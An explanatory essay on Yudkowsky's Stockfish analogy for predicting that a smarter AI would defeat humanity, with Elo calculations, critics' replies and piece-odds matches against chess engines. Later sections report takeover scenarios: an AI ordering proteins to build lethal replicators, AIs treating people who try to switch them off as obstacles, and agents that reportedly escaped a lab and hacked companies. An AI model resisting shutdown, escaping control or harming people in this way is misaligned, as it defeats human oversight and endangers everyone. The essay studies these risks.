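# Yudkowsky's Stockfish analogy: predicting that a stronger mind wins without predicting how

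## 2008 to 2015: why a winner can be predicted when the moves cannot

A weak chess player facing a very strong one cannot predict the strong player's next move, but can predict with near certainty who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humanity would be in the same position in a conflict with a much smarter AI, and that being unable to describe in advance how the AI would win would be no reason to expect it to lose.

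Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) lists him as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. In 2008, his example of the stronger player was Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. He later used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, and from 2023, when he took the argument to a wide public, he used Stockfish. Stockfish is a free, open-source chess program that volunteers develop, and by September 2026 it had reached version 19. When the Stockfish team released version 18, it described the program as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. On the fastest machines, Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions a second.

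Chess has an unusually good measure of how much stronger one player is than another. The World Chess Federation adopted the Elo rating in 1971. Each player carries a number, which rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces the system to one idea: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points over a series of games. In the usual form, a player A with rating Ra who meets a player B with rating Rb has the expected score

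E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

The expected score is A's average points per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 200-point rating advantage gives a little under 0.76.

According to Chessdom's *New record*, Stockfish has reached 3,707 points on the rating list of the Top Chess Engine Championship. The human record is 2,882, set by Magnus Carlsen in May 2014. If Stockfish's rating is rounded to 3,700, the gap is 818 points. The Elo formula then gives Carlsen at his peak an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), or about 0.9%, which is equivalent to one draw and 55 losses in 56 games.

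The 0.9% figure is rough, because engines earn their ratings against engines and humans earn theirs against humans. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, asked a computer-chess forum how Stockfish could have almost 3,800 points on a list of fast games and 3,600 on a list of slower ones. John Kominek, who tests engines, answered that the lists are unconnected pools. Each ranks its own members accurately, but the method doesn't ensure that a 2,800-point program is an even match for a 2,800-point grandmaster. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 3,829 on one list and 4,093 on another. Under the formula, those ratings would lower Carlsen's expected score to about 0.4% or 0.1%. Kominek also points to an error in the other direction, since the stronger of two humans far apart in rating tends to score less than the formula predicts. The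 9 in "0.9%" therefore means little, though nobody in these discussions doubts that Stockfish would win.

The formula forecasts the next result from two summaries of past results. Nothing in it refers to chess, so a person who has never learned how the knight moves can use it.

### Kasparov, Mr. G and the drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence* (October 2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that someone is skilled if the belief doesn't help predict what that person will do. He imagines Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart. To guess either player's move, he can only pick the best move he can find himself, so he would predict the same move for both in any given position. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and he wonders whether this belief is "a cleverly masked form of total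 ignorance".

Yudkowsky answers that the belief is about how the game ends. Every final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw, or a win for Mr. G. (Yudkowsky counts resignation as a legal move that leads to a lost position.) Believing that Kasparov is better means putting more probability on the class of positions where he wins, and the strength of the belief is how much probability goes there. That class is enormous, so the belief barely narrows down where the pieces will stand. It is still a real prediction, because a vast number of other final positions would falsify it.

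The Elo formula can quantify this prediction. Suppose Mr. G is rated 2,600, roughly where players start to be called strong grandmasters, and Kasparov has his peak rating of 2,851. Kasparov's expected score is then about 81%. A single game would be weak evidence for or against that figure, but a match of fifty games would test it quite well, and a spectator could keep score without understanding any of the moves.

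Yudkowsky's second example has no opponent. A friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took a different route. He finds this remarkable because prediction usually means either simulating each step or using a shortcut that skips them. To forecast the Solar System in detail, one starts from the present positions of the planets and runs a model forward step by step. For some simple problems, a shortcut is enough. One can work out, without imagining each turn, that a coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute will show heads after a hundred minutes. That shortcut also works for any minute along the way, such as minute 37, whereas the method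 that predicts the airport cannot predict the turn at any intersection and does not use the starting point.

Yudkowsky's prediction does require some knowledge of the friend. He has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, and believe that the friend plans well enough to get there and knows the city. That last belief is about the city as well as the friend, but Yudkowsky can hold it without knowing any of the streets himself.

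All of this is easy to establish in chess. The rules define winning, and a grandmaster in a serious game wants to win. Years of recorded results establish the grandmaster's skill. Both players can see all 64 squares, so Kasparov faces nothing like the unfamiliar district that might confuse a driver. Unlike the car ride, however, chess involves an opponent who is trying to prevent the outcome. A player has to be good enough to beat that particular opponent, which is why predicting a result requires the difference between the two players' ratings.

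Yudkowsky calls whatever can produce such situations an "optimization process", meaning anything that steers the future towards a narrow set of outcomes. Intelligence is one kind, and natural selection is another, since biologists cannot predict the exact form of the next organism either.

### Pinballs and thermostats

Several readers commented under the essay that the situation was unremarkable. One asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?", and pointed out that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom.

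One answer was that people do follow the pinball's path when they forecast where it will end up, but too quickly to notice. At every point the ball can reach, they expect it to move down, until it can go no lower. If the hole were raised above the table or walled off, the forecast would change at once, because every imagined path would end somewhere else. Chess players sacrifice a piece to gain more later, but water, as another reader remarked, does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

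The most exact reply was that the odds of each bounce in the machine, left or right, are enough to prove that the ball reaches the bottom. The odds that an observer like Yudkowsky would assign to each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to prove that Kasparov wins unless one also knows that he is trying to win. A reader who proposed entropy as an optimization process met a related objection. Entropy tends towards states that make up nearly all the possible states, so predicting that a system will end in one of them says almost nothing, whereas a win for Kasparov is a small target that he has to hit against resistance.

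The thermostat is a harder case. When it is set to 20°C, the room's temperature is predictable indefinitely, but when the heating will switch on is not, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The reader who raised it said that every control system behaves this way, and that the driver and Kasparov are further examples. The result is predictable because the system selects its actions to produce it. On this view Kasparov wasn't mysterious either. People simply knew almost nothing about how he won, but they knew from his record that he could. Another reader replied that this was the essay's point, and the two do seem to agree on the logic of the prediction.

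The rest of the argument depends on a difference between the thermostat and Kasparov. The thermostat is unpredictable because the forecaster lacks facts about the room. Someone who knew its settings and watched the thermometer could predict every switch. Yudkowsky, watching Kasparov, sees the whole board and knows every rule, and as Regan points out, chess has no hidden cards and no dice. He still cannot predict the move, because he lacks the calculation, and no further fact about the position would supply it.

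### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky named this condition after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes at length Vinge's explanation of why he never wrote the sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which was to be about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He had once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that an author should keep supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also concluded that once minds greater than human exist, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. The remark appears in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection that the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates to 1987.

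Yudkowsky's version of the rule for authors is that they cannot write characters much smarter than themselves. Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote on AI, applies the rule to real agents, using Deep Blue as the example. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could make the same moves yourself and play as well as it does. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves.

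The argument rules out only predicting all of Deep Blue's moves. A beginner can often predict some of them, such as that Deep Blue will recapture when its queen is taken. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the rule holds only in domains too complicated for perfect play, and that it concerns prediction without the help of a machine. A reader objected there that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get its exact moves. That is true in principle, though the reader granted that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. The argument still holds, because a person who did this could play those moves and so would play as well as Deep Blue.

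Yudkowsky holds that people can still know something about minds smarter than their own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines his term as the state of being less confident about an agent's exact actions, but more confident about their final outcome, because the agent is smarter. Deep Blue's programmers were in this state. In building a program that could play better than they could, they gave up the ability to guess its moves, but they knew the standard it used to choose them and that it would try to win.

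### RandomBlue

Uncertainty about a stronger player's moves differs from uncertainty about dice. Yudkowsky discussed the difference in "Expected Creative Surprises", published on 24 October 2008. The summary in *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* describes the unpredictability of intelligence as "not at all like noise or randomness". To separate the two, Yudkowsky invented a player that picked its moves at random from his own guesses about what Kasparov would play. Arbital's later version calls this player RandomBlue.

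In this thought experiment, you play Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down a probability for every legal move. You can always keep these probabilities calibrated, however little you know. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, you give each 5%, and over many turns the moves you gave 5% will be played about 5% of the time. RandomBlue is a player that picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. So you give each move the same probability whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

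When Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you should think worse of your own prospects. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so you thought the move unlikely because you expected that Deep Blue would probably find a better one, and it found none. Your favourite move may have been worse than you believed, but that alone would not lift a move you had ranked near the bottom above all the others. More likely, the surprising move is much stronger than it looked to you. You can't infer this when RandomBlue makes the same move, because RandomBlue picks its moves at random. You still have good reason to think the move poor, and you can expect to win sooner.

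Chess history has a real example of the bad kind of surprise. Regan recounts that players long took it as an axiom that a king and rook defending against a king and queen must stay close together. Computers then moved the rook far away, which looked like a blunder to humans, and often held out for up to 31 moves before losing the rook. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who wrote the program Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against Belle. Browne failed at his first attempt. After long study he succeeded at his second, capturing the rook on move 50, the last the rules allowed.

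How much worse RandomBlue plays than Deep Blue depends on who assigns the probabilities to the moves. In the 2008 version, RandomBlue would occasionally open with a terrible pawn move because Yudkowsky had given that move a small probability. If Kasparov assigned the probabilities, RandomBlue would be a dangerous opponent for nearly everyone. A forecaster who had solved chess could assign exact probabilities to Deep Blue's errors, if it made any, and would gain nothing from distinguishing RandomBlue from Deep Blue.

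A logically omniscient observer knows everything that follows from what they already know. The rules and the position on the board settle which moves win, so this observer would know those moves. They would also follow your percentages through every line of play to the end of the game, so they could not hold the same move-by-move forecasts for two opponents while expecting different results. You can do this because you are unable to carry out the calculation. Your opinion about how the game will end therefore has to come from what you know about how the opponent chooses moves.

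Suppose your opponent starts with a won game and has 40 turns to play. Each turn offers three moves that look alike to you, but only one keeps the win. You can't tell which, so on every turn you give each move a probability of one third, whether the opponent is an expert who always finds the right move or a player who chooses at random. The expert is still certain to win, but the random player wins only by choosing the right move 40 times in a row, which has probability (1/3)^40, or about 8 in 10^20.

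Your one third was the probability that the opponent would play a particular move, not that the move would be right. Already on the first turn, the expert's move is right with probability 1 and the random player's with probability 1/3. An observer who could tell which move kept the win would use those probabilities to predict that move, so the forecasts for the two players would differ and there would be no puzzle.

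Now suppose that on one turn you think move A is 90% likely to be the right one, B 8% and C 2%, and the opponent plays C. If the opponent is the expert, you learn that C was right and that you had misread the position. If it is the player who follows your percentages, you learn nothing about C, and there is still a 98% chance that the win is gone.

The toy case assumes an expert who never errs. An expert who finds the right move 99% of the time gets through all 40 turns without an error only 67% of the time, and one who finds it 95% of the time does so only 13% of the time. A single error matters less in real chess, because a weaker opponent usually fails to exploit it and soon makes a worse one. Confidence in the outcome therefore depends on how much more skilled one player is than the other, and a long game helps the stronger player only as long as that advantage holds from move to move.

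### Tic-tac-toe and the upset board

Yudkowsky himself set limits to the idea. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), he wrote that even a flawless tic-tac-toe player can only draw against someone who has learned the basic strategies, because humans can play the game perfectly. Chess differs only because perfect play is too complex for humans in practice. Regan notes that almost everyone believes the starting position is a draw, as computer scientists have proved for checkers, so a human who somehow knew perfect play could probably hold Stockfish to a draw. Perfect tables exist for positions with up to seven pieces, but they fill 140 terabytes, and some of the wins in them take 545 moves. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an explanation by the group AISafety.info, places any real conflict between AI and humans among the domains that, like chess, are too rich for anyone to memorise.

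He also warned against inferring that an AI is more competent than humans because it surprises them. An AI may keep surprising humans by searching a part of the possibilities that they handle badly, yet be less competent than they are overall. Many anecdotes about programs doing strange things are examples of this. Surprise is a bad sign only if there is already reason to think the opponent is strong.

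His remaining limit concerns the boundary of the game. A novice playing the best chess program cannot imagine everything it might do in the game, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Yudkowsky called the program "cognitively uncontainable" on the 64 squares, meaning that the novice cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, but easily containable in the world around them. He did not think this boundary was always secure. A tic-tac-toe program would have options outside the rules of tic-tac-toe if it could turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the Internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face, because every game, and every computer that plays one, is part of the real world.

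## 2023 to 2026: Stockfish in the public case about AI risk

In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky began explaining his views to a much larger audience, and Stockfish replaced Kasparov and Deep Blue in his chess analogy. That February he was a guest on a cryptocurrency podcast, and in Bankless' *Full Transcript* he uses Stockfish to explain "efficiency of action", an idea that has little to do with predicting moves. Stockfish's move may not be the best possible, but even after seeing it, you cannot find a better one without consulting a stronger program. He compares this to the price of Microsoft shares, which already reflects whatever an ordinary investor knows about the company.

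A superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task, would be to all of humanity what Stockfish is to a human chess player. Anyone who thought they saw a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken. Yudkowsky himself added the caveat that Stockfish plays "on a very narrow board" and that its superiority at chess does not make it superior at everything.

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected "a total loss" if humanity faced a superhuman intelligence that opposed it, and compared this to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, the 11th century fighting the 21st, and Australopithecus, an extinct relative of modern humans,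 fighting Homo sapiens. He used the chess example to show the size of the mismatch, and did not discuss predicting moves in the passage.

Replacing the best human player with a child greatly lowers the human's chances. The Elo formula gives Carlsen at his peak an expected score of about 0.9% against Stockfish rated 3,700. For a child rated 1,000, the gap is 2,700 points and the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^6.75), or one point in about 5.6 million games, a figure nobody could check. But Yudkowsky chose the child, and nothing about chess determines whether humanity would be in the child's position or Carlsen's.

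Yudkowsky repeated the argument about prediction in his TED talk the same year. He predicted that humanity would end up facing something smarter than itself that did not want what humans want. He could not say exactly how the conflict would go, for the same reason that he could not say exactly how a listener would lose to Stockfish, but he could say who would win. He expected the smarter side to use strategies and technologies that would kill quickly and reliably, rather than "marching robot armies with glowing red eyes".

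Afterwards the host asked Yudkowsky for one or two ways an AI might gain control of things in the physical world. Yudkowsky brought up chess again, and then an air conditioner. He said that if someone sent its design back to the 11th century, in enough detail for people to build it, they would still be surprised when cold air came out, because they didn't know the relation between temperature and pressure that it uses. He then named some possibilities, such as a virus that gives people a cold and makes them easier to persuade, but warned that the further he went, the harder he would be to follow.

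A weak chess player knows every rule but can't work out what follows from them, whereas the 11th-century builders of the air conditioner don't know one of the rules it depends on. This difference makes an AI's methods even harder to foresee than a chess program's, but it gives less support to the prediction that the AI would succeed. The builders could predict that the machine would cool the room only if they knew what it was for and had reason to trust whoever sent the design.

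Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The page *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* in the book's online supplement repeats the argument with Stockfish 17 and extends it to AIs that steer the real world.

In a long footnote, the authors explain how someone can be more certain of a game's result than of its moves. They give the earlier answer that a player who knows the rules still cannot work out everything that follows from them. They add that Stockfish can't either, though it can be thought of as knowing more of these consequences than a human does. They had expected this to be a standard idea in computer science and were surprised that it wasn't.

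In interviews about the book, historical comparisons often took the place of the Stockfish analogy. On 25 September 2025, in Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Soares said that predicting how to fight a superintelligence would be like people in 1800 predicting how to fight a modern army. *foyle's shortform* quotes a more elaborate version that Yudkowsky gave on the podcast Modern Wisdom late that year. In it, Aztecs on the coast see a ship approaching that is too big for them to have built. One suggests that the strangers might also have sticks that make a noise, after which people fall over. Another asks where that idea came from, since nobody knows how to make such a stick.

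### Three jobs and the premises behind them

In the public case about AI risk, Yudkowsky uses the comparison with Stockfish to explain why he gives no detailed forecast of how an AI would defeat humanity, and to support his claim that the outcome is predictable anyway. He also uses it to convey how lopsided the contest would be.

The explanation for the missing details comes from the older argument that only a player as good as Deep Blue could predict all its moves. That argument still allows examples, and Yudkowsky gave one on Bankless. An AI emails instructions to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, pays someone to mix what arrives in the mail, and so builds microscopic machines that multiply and kill everyone at the same moment. He called this the disaster to expect from an AI as smart as he is, and said that a smarter one might think of something better. He therefore means his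 scenarios as a minimum. Showing that this one would fail would not refute his forecast, but it would remove one reason to think that some such plan exists.

The claim about outcomes also follows the 2008 argument, but that argument supports only the prediction that the AI will get what it is steering towards. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to cure malaria and harm nobody would probably cure malaria. Predicting human extinction requires the further assumptions that there will be a conflict, that the AI's goal is incompatible with human survival, and that the gap in ability is very large. In chess, the rules make the players opponents with incompatible goals, and the ratings measure the gap in ability.

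The conclusion depends heavily on these three additions. Suppose someone gives each an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, and is 99% sure that the AI would win if all three hold. The logic of predicting a winner bears only on the 99%. The chance of the whole is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 51%. Raising the 99% to 100% adds half a percentage point, while raising each of the three additions to 95% brings the total to about 85%.

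Yudkowsky and his colleagues argue for the premises separately. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from MIRI that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, lists them as distinct claims: AI will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Soares divided the argument similarly for Bateman and said that the book covers every part. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he identified five questions that a listener might take to be the basic one, and separated the question of why an AI would kill people from the question of how.

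Yudkowsky's argument that an AI's goals would be incompatible with ours starts from how developers make AI. They understand the process that adjusts the numbers inside the system, but not the system that results, so it can end up with drives that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and humans depend on those resources too. An AI could therefore destroy people without hating them, as builders destroy an ants' nest when they put up a skyscraper.

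Soares does use chess to support the premise that there would be a conflict, though in a different way. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview from late 2025, he describes an early chess program that loses its games and sometimes throws away its queen for nothing. Nobody could make it a strong player and keep that habit, because a program that wins has to defend its queen. He thinks that an AI able to finish long and difficult tasks will likewise have learned to get around obstacles, and people trying to switch it off are an obstacle. He grants that developers might train an AI to overcome every kind of interference except their own, but thinks this would be unnatural and tricky.

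The book's sixth chapter is about the size of the gap, and *We'd Lose*, the online resource for that chapter, adds reasons why trying to contain a superintelligence or keep up with it would be risky. Soares told Mounk that he uses "intelligence" to mean the ability that humans have and mice lack, which took humans from bare hands to nuclear weapons, rather than chess-playing ability or book learning. If an AI were better than the best human at every mental task, thought a thousand times faster and ran on computers that nobody knew about, he said, he would be "pretty surprised" if it could not wreak havoc.

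### Testing a forecast that has no path

Some critics distrust forecasts that predict an outcome without explaining how it will happen. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objects to treating the physical world as a chessboard, where one can be certain that a smarter opponent will win without predicting how.

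A related complaint is that nobody can test such a forecast. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this charge in general terms against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, and they write that the company's critics accuse it of work that will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory that predicts something about earlier systems. They call a theory that predicts only how future superintelligences will behave "functionally unfalsifiable".

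Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a system trained to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reply to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone, a suspicion compatible with anything the co-worker does.

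Their essay mainly attacks the theory that AIs will have alien goals, rather than the lack of an explanation of how an AI would win, and it never mentions chess. The comparison with Stockfish does not support that theory. If they are right, there may be no hostile AI, and it hardly matters how reliably one would win.

The demand for a test is easy to meet in chess. "Stockfish will beat you" does not specify any moves, but anyone with a computer can check it in an evening, and even one loss by Stockfish would be surprising enough to investigate. A forecast can therefore be testable without describing how the outcome will come about. A reader who commented on the essay defended the wider case differently, arguing that there are reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little. That may be true, but it also leaves fewer observations that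 could count against the theory.

Confidence that Stockfish will beat you rests on its past games, even if none were against you. Elo ratings can forecast the first game between two players because both have played others in the same pool. Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky said in the TED talk that humanity could not learn from losing to one because everyone would be dead. The prediction that a superintelligence would win therefore has to rest on something other than past results.

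Board games are one possible test of an AI's ability. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence that AI can pass humans quickly and keep improving, but poor evidence about a conflict in the real world. Stockfish's rating is hard to compare with Carlsen's because their results come from separate pools, and Go results are similarly separate from results in persuading people or running factories. Tests in those fields would be more useful, but they would have to come before any conflict. Otherwise a defender of the forecast could explain away a human victory by saying that the AI had not been smart enough.

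Historical wars support the claim that a large lead in technology decides a war. In Yudkowsky's example, an Aztec sees a ship and infers that its builders may also have better weapons, much as a chess player might judge a stranger by one impressive game. But people in the 11th and 21st centuries differ in what they know and hardly at all in intelligence, so such cases don't show whether greater intelligence would give an AI that kind of lead before anyone could stop it.

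Since the book appeared, AI systems have also had small clashes with the people running them. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. These incidents are evidence that AIs can act against their makers' wishes, which bears on whether a conflict would occur. They are much weaker evidence about who would win, since humanity survived them.

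Barnett and colleagues had predicted a period in which AIs could resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compared such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world, and they expect developers to use the time to find and correct faults. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a correction tested on an AI too weak to win must still work the first time it is used on an AI that could win. The record in Go lends their answer some support. At the start of that year, past results suggested that even the weakest human professional would beat the best program, but by the end of the year the best program could beat the strongest professional.

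## From 2023: can extra pieces beat a stronger engine?

Chess players start with the same pieces, but in a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with nearly all the resources. It has the soldiers, factories and power stations, and the AI would at first run on computers that people own and can switch off. Critics of the chess analogy therefore turned to games with material odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, such as the queen ("queen odds").

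In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested whether extra pieces could beat Stockfish. titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles saw no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

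### An amateur with an extra queen

By a rough conversion from online ratings, titotal is rated about 1,100 Elo. The opponent was Stockfish 14 at level 8, the highest on Lichess, with one second per move. If Stockfish's rating is 3,549, as titotal assumed, then by the Elo formula titotal would score one point in 1.3 million games with equal pieces. When Stockfish played with pieces missing, titotal did far better than that.

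| Stockfish plays without | titotal's result | Equivalent Elo, as stated | Equivalent Elo, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games | 3,900 | 3,930 |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games | 3,549 | 3,549 |
| Rook | 1 win in about 50 games | 2,750 | 2,870 |
| Knight | a few games, all lost | – | – |

The "equivalent Elo" is the rating of a player who would score as well against Stockfish with all its pieces. For a score of E it is

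3549 − 400 × log10((1 − E)/E)

A score of 2% at rook odds implies a rating of 3,549 − 676, or about 2,870. The 2,750 titotal gave corresponds to a score of 1%. The error matters little, because a true rate of 1% or 5% could also easily produce one win in fifty games, and 5% would imply a rating of about 3,040.

titotal won by exchanging pieces. On the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. At queen odds, titotal therefore began with 39 points against 30. After both sides exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18. The lead had grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less, because rooks start in the corners and usually come into play late. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

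titotal concluded from this that some imbalances of resources are too great for any intelligence to overcome. Miles's reasoning would have made it equally "obvious" that Stockfish wins without its queen, but it doesn't. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity. A less intelligent AI that people could control might also help defeat it.

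In the essay, titotal grants that the games reveal very little about what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict. Having 30% more people would fall far short, since outnumbered generals have often won, and titotal expects secrecy, betrayal and new technology to favour the cleverer side.

### An engine that expects perfect answers

On the forum LessWrong, where titotal also posted the essay as *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, readers replied that Stockfish is bad at this kind of game. One of them, gwern, pointed out that its developers test and tune it for ordinary chess, so a game that starts without a queen is unlike anything they prepared it for. Another, lc, objected that Stockfish cannot take an opponent's weaknesses into account.

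Stockfish chooses its move assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. This works very well when the sides are equal. But when Stockfish is a queen down, every line loses against perfect replies, so it looks for the one that loses most slowly. One reader saw this when practising endgames. Stockfish's king would run away to delay checkmate as long as possible, leaving its other pieces undefended, and the reader won easily despite having little idea how to force a win. A human in a lost position would instead avoid exchanges, complicate the game and set traps, even ones that a perfect opponent would punish.

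lc compared Stockfish to an AI that never sends a laboratory the recipe for its secret weapon, because it assumes that the staff are as clever as it is and will see what the mixture does.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time cannot be exploited and will score 50% on average against anybody, even an opponent who always throws rock. A player who noticed that habit and always threw paper would score 100%, but the opponent could notice too and switch to scissors.

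A rough comparison with human players suggests that the readers were right about Stockfish. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that a player rated 1,400 can give knight odds to one rated 1,100, so a knight makes up for about 300 points at titotal's level. Two bishops are worth a little more than two knights, perhaps 700 points, yet they made titotal an even match for an opponent rated about 2,450 points higher. Four games are weak evidence, but a club player rated 1,800 might have done as well as Stockfish.

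Kaufman also explained why a handicap matters more to strong players. He valued a knight at around 1,000 points for an international master (the title below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, because weak players soon lose a piece by accident anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong amateur, even when he started without his queen.

### Komodo and Leela without a knight

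Kaufman had already tested knight odds in April 2020, when his engine Komodo, the reigning computer world champion, played six games without a knight against David Smerdon, a semi-retired grandmaster. Smerdon had 15 minutes for each game plus 10 seconds for each move, and he won 5–1. Kaufman concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at that speed, Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*.

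In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes how he did it. He blundered the extra piece away early in the first game and lost. After that he stopped looking for the strongest moves and made simplifying the position his priority, even giving up pawns to trade queens. On the second day he chose an opening that locks the pawns in the centre and leaves little room for tactics.

About three-quarters of the people who made predictions before the match backed Komodo. Its 900-point rating advantage gave it an expected score of 99.5%, but the extra knight gave Smerdon a winning position. Hardly anyone predicted a close match, and Smerdon suspects most people considered only one of the two advantages. Elo ratings alone could not predict the winner, because they come from games with equal pieces.

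Four years later, an extra knight was no longer enough to beat a stronger engine. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free chess program that judges positions with a neural network. Its ordinary networks played badly when they started with missing pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), a network that began without a bishop seemed to play as if the bishop were still on the board. Volunteers then trained a network to play with missing pieces. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they used knight-odds games between Leela and an engine that imitates strong human play.

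Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives results from before and after the change. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary Leela network at knight odds, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game against the new network, lost six and drew seven. Marcogio9 reports that in an unofficial match at Smerdon's handicap and time limit, the new network won 14 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew two and lost two. It scored 83% of the points, the same share that Smerdon had taken from Komodo.

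Leela's developers also found that searching longer could make it play worse. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, wrote that with a deeper search the engine just rates every move as hopeless and picks the one that would last longest against Stockfish. The team therefore limited Leela to 20,000 positions a move at knight odds, which takes about a second, and to 800 at queen odds. Against Benjamin, who had an hour for each game, Leela did badly on the first day. The team then raised the limit to 30,000, and Leela won the rest of the match by one game.

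These results complicate the older argument that a strong player's surprising move is probably better than it looks. Some of Leela's odd moves are bad, and a strong engine would refute them. But they are good against humans, and only humans, so a human who sees one still has reason to worry.

### From blitz to tournament speed

Benjamin, a three-time US champion then rated about 2,480, had practised against Leela at ten minutes a game plus three seconds a move. Earlier in the same discussion, Kaufman (2024–25) reports that Benjamin scored 94% at queen odds and 28% at rook odds. At knight odds he won one game, drew 14 and lost 62, a score of about 10%. The size of the handicap decided which player was the favourite. Benjamin's 94% is close to the 90% that titotal, rated nearly 1,400 points lower, scored against Stockfish at queen odds.

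Most odds games are fast, and humans blunder more when short of time. A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test. The human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, running up to twelve games at once on a single 5090 graphics card and the rest on an older 4090. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five of its 31 games at rook odds, against players with an average rating of 2,166.

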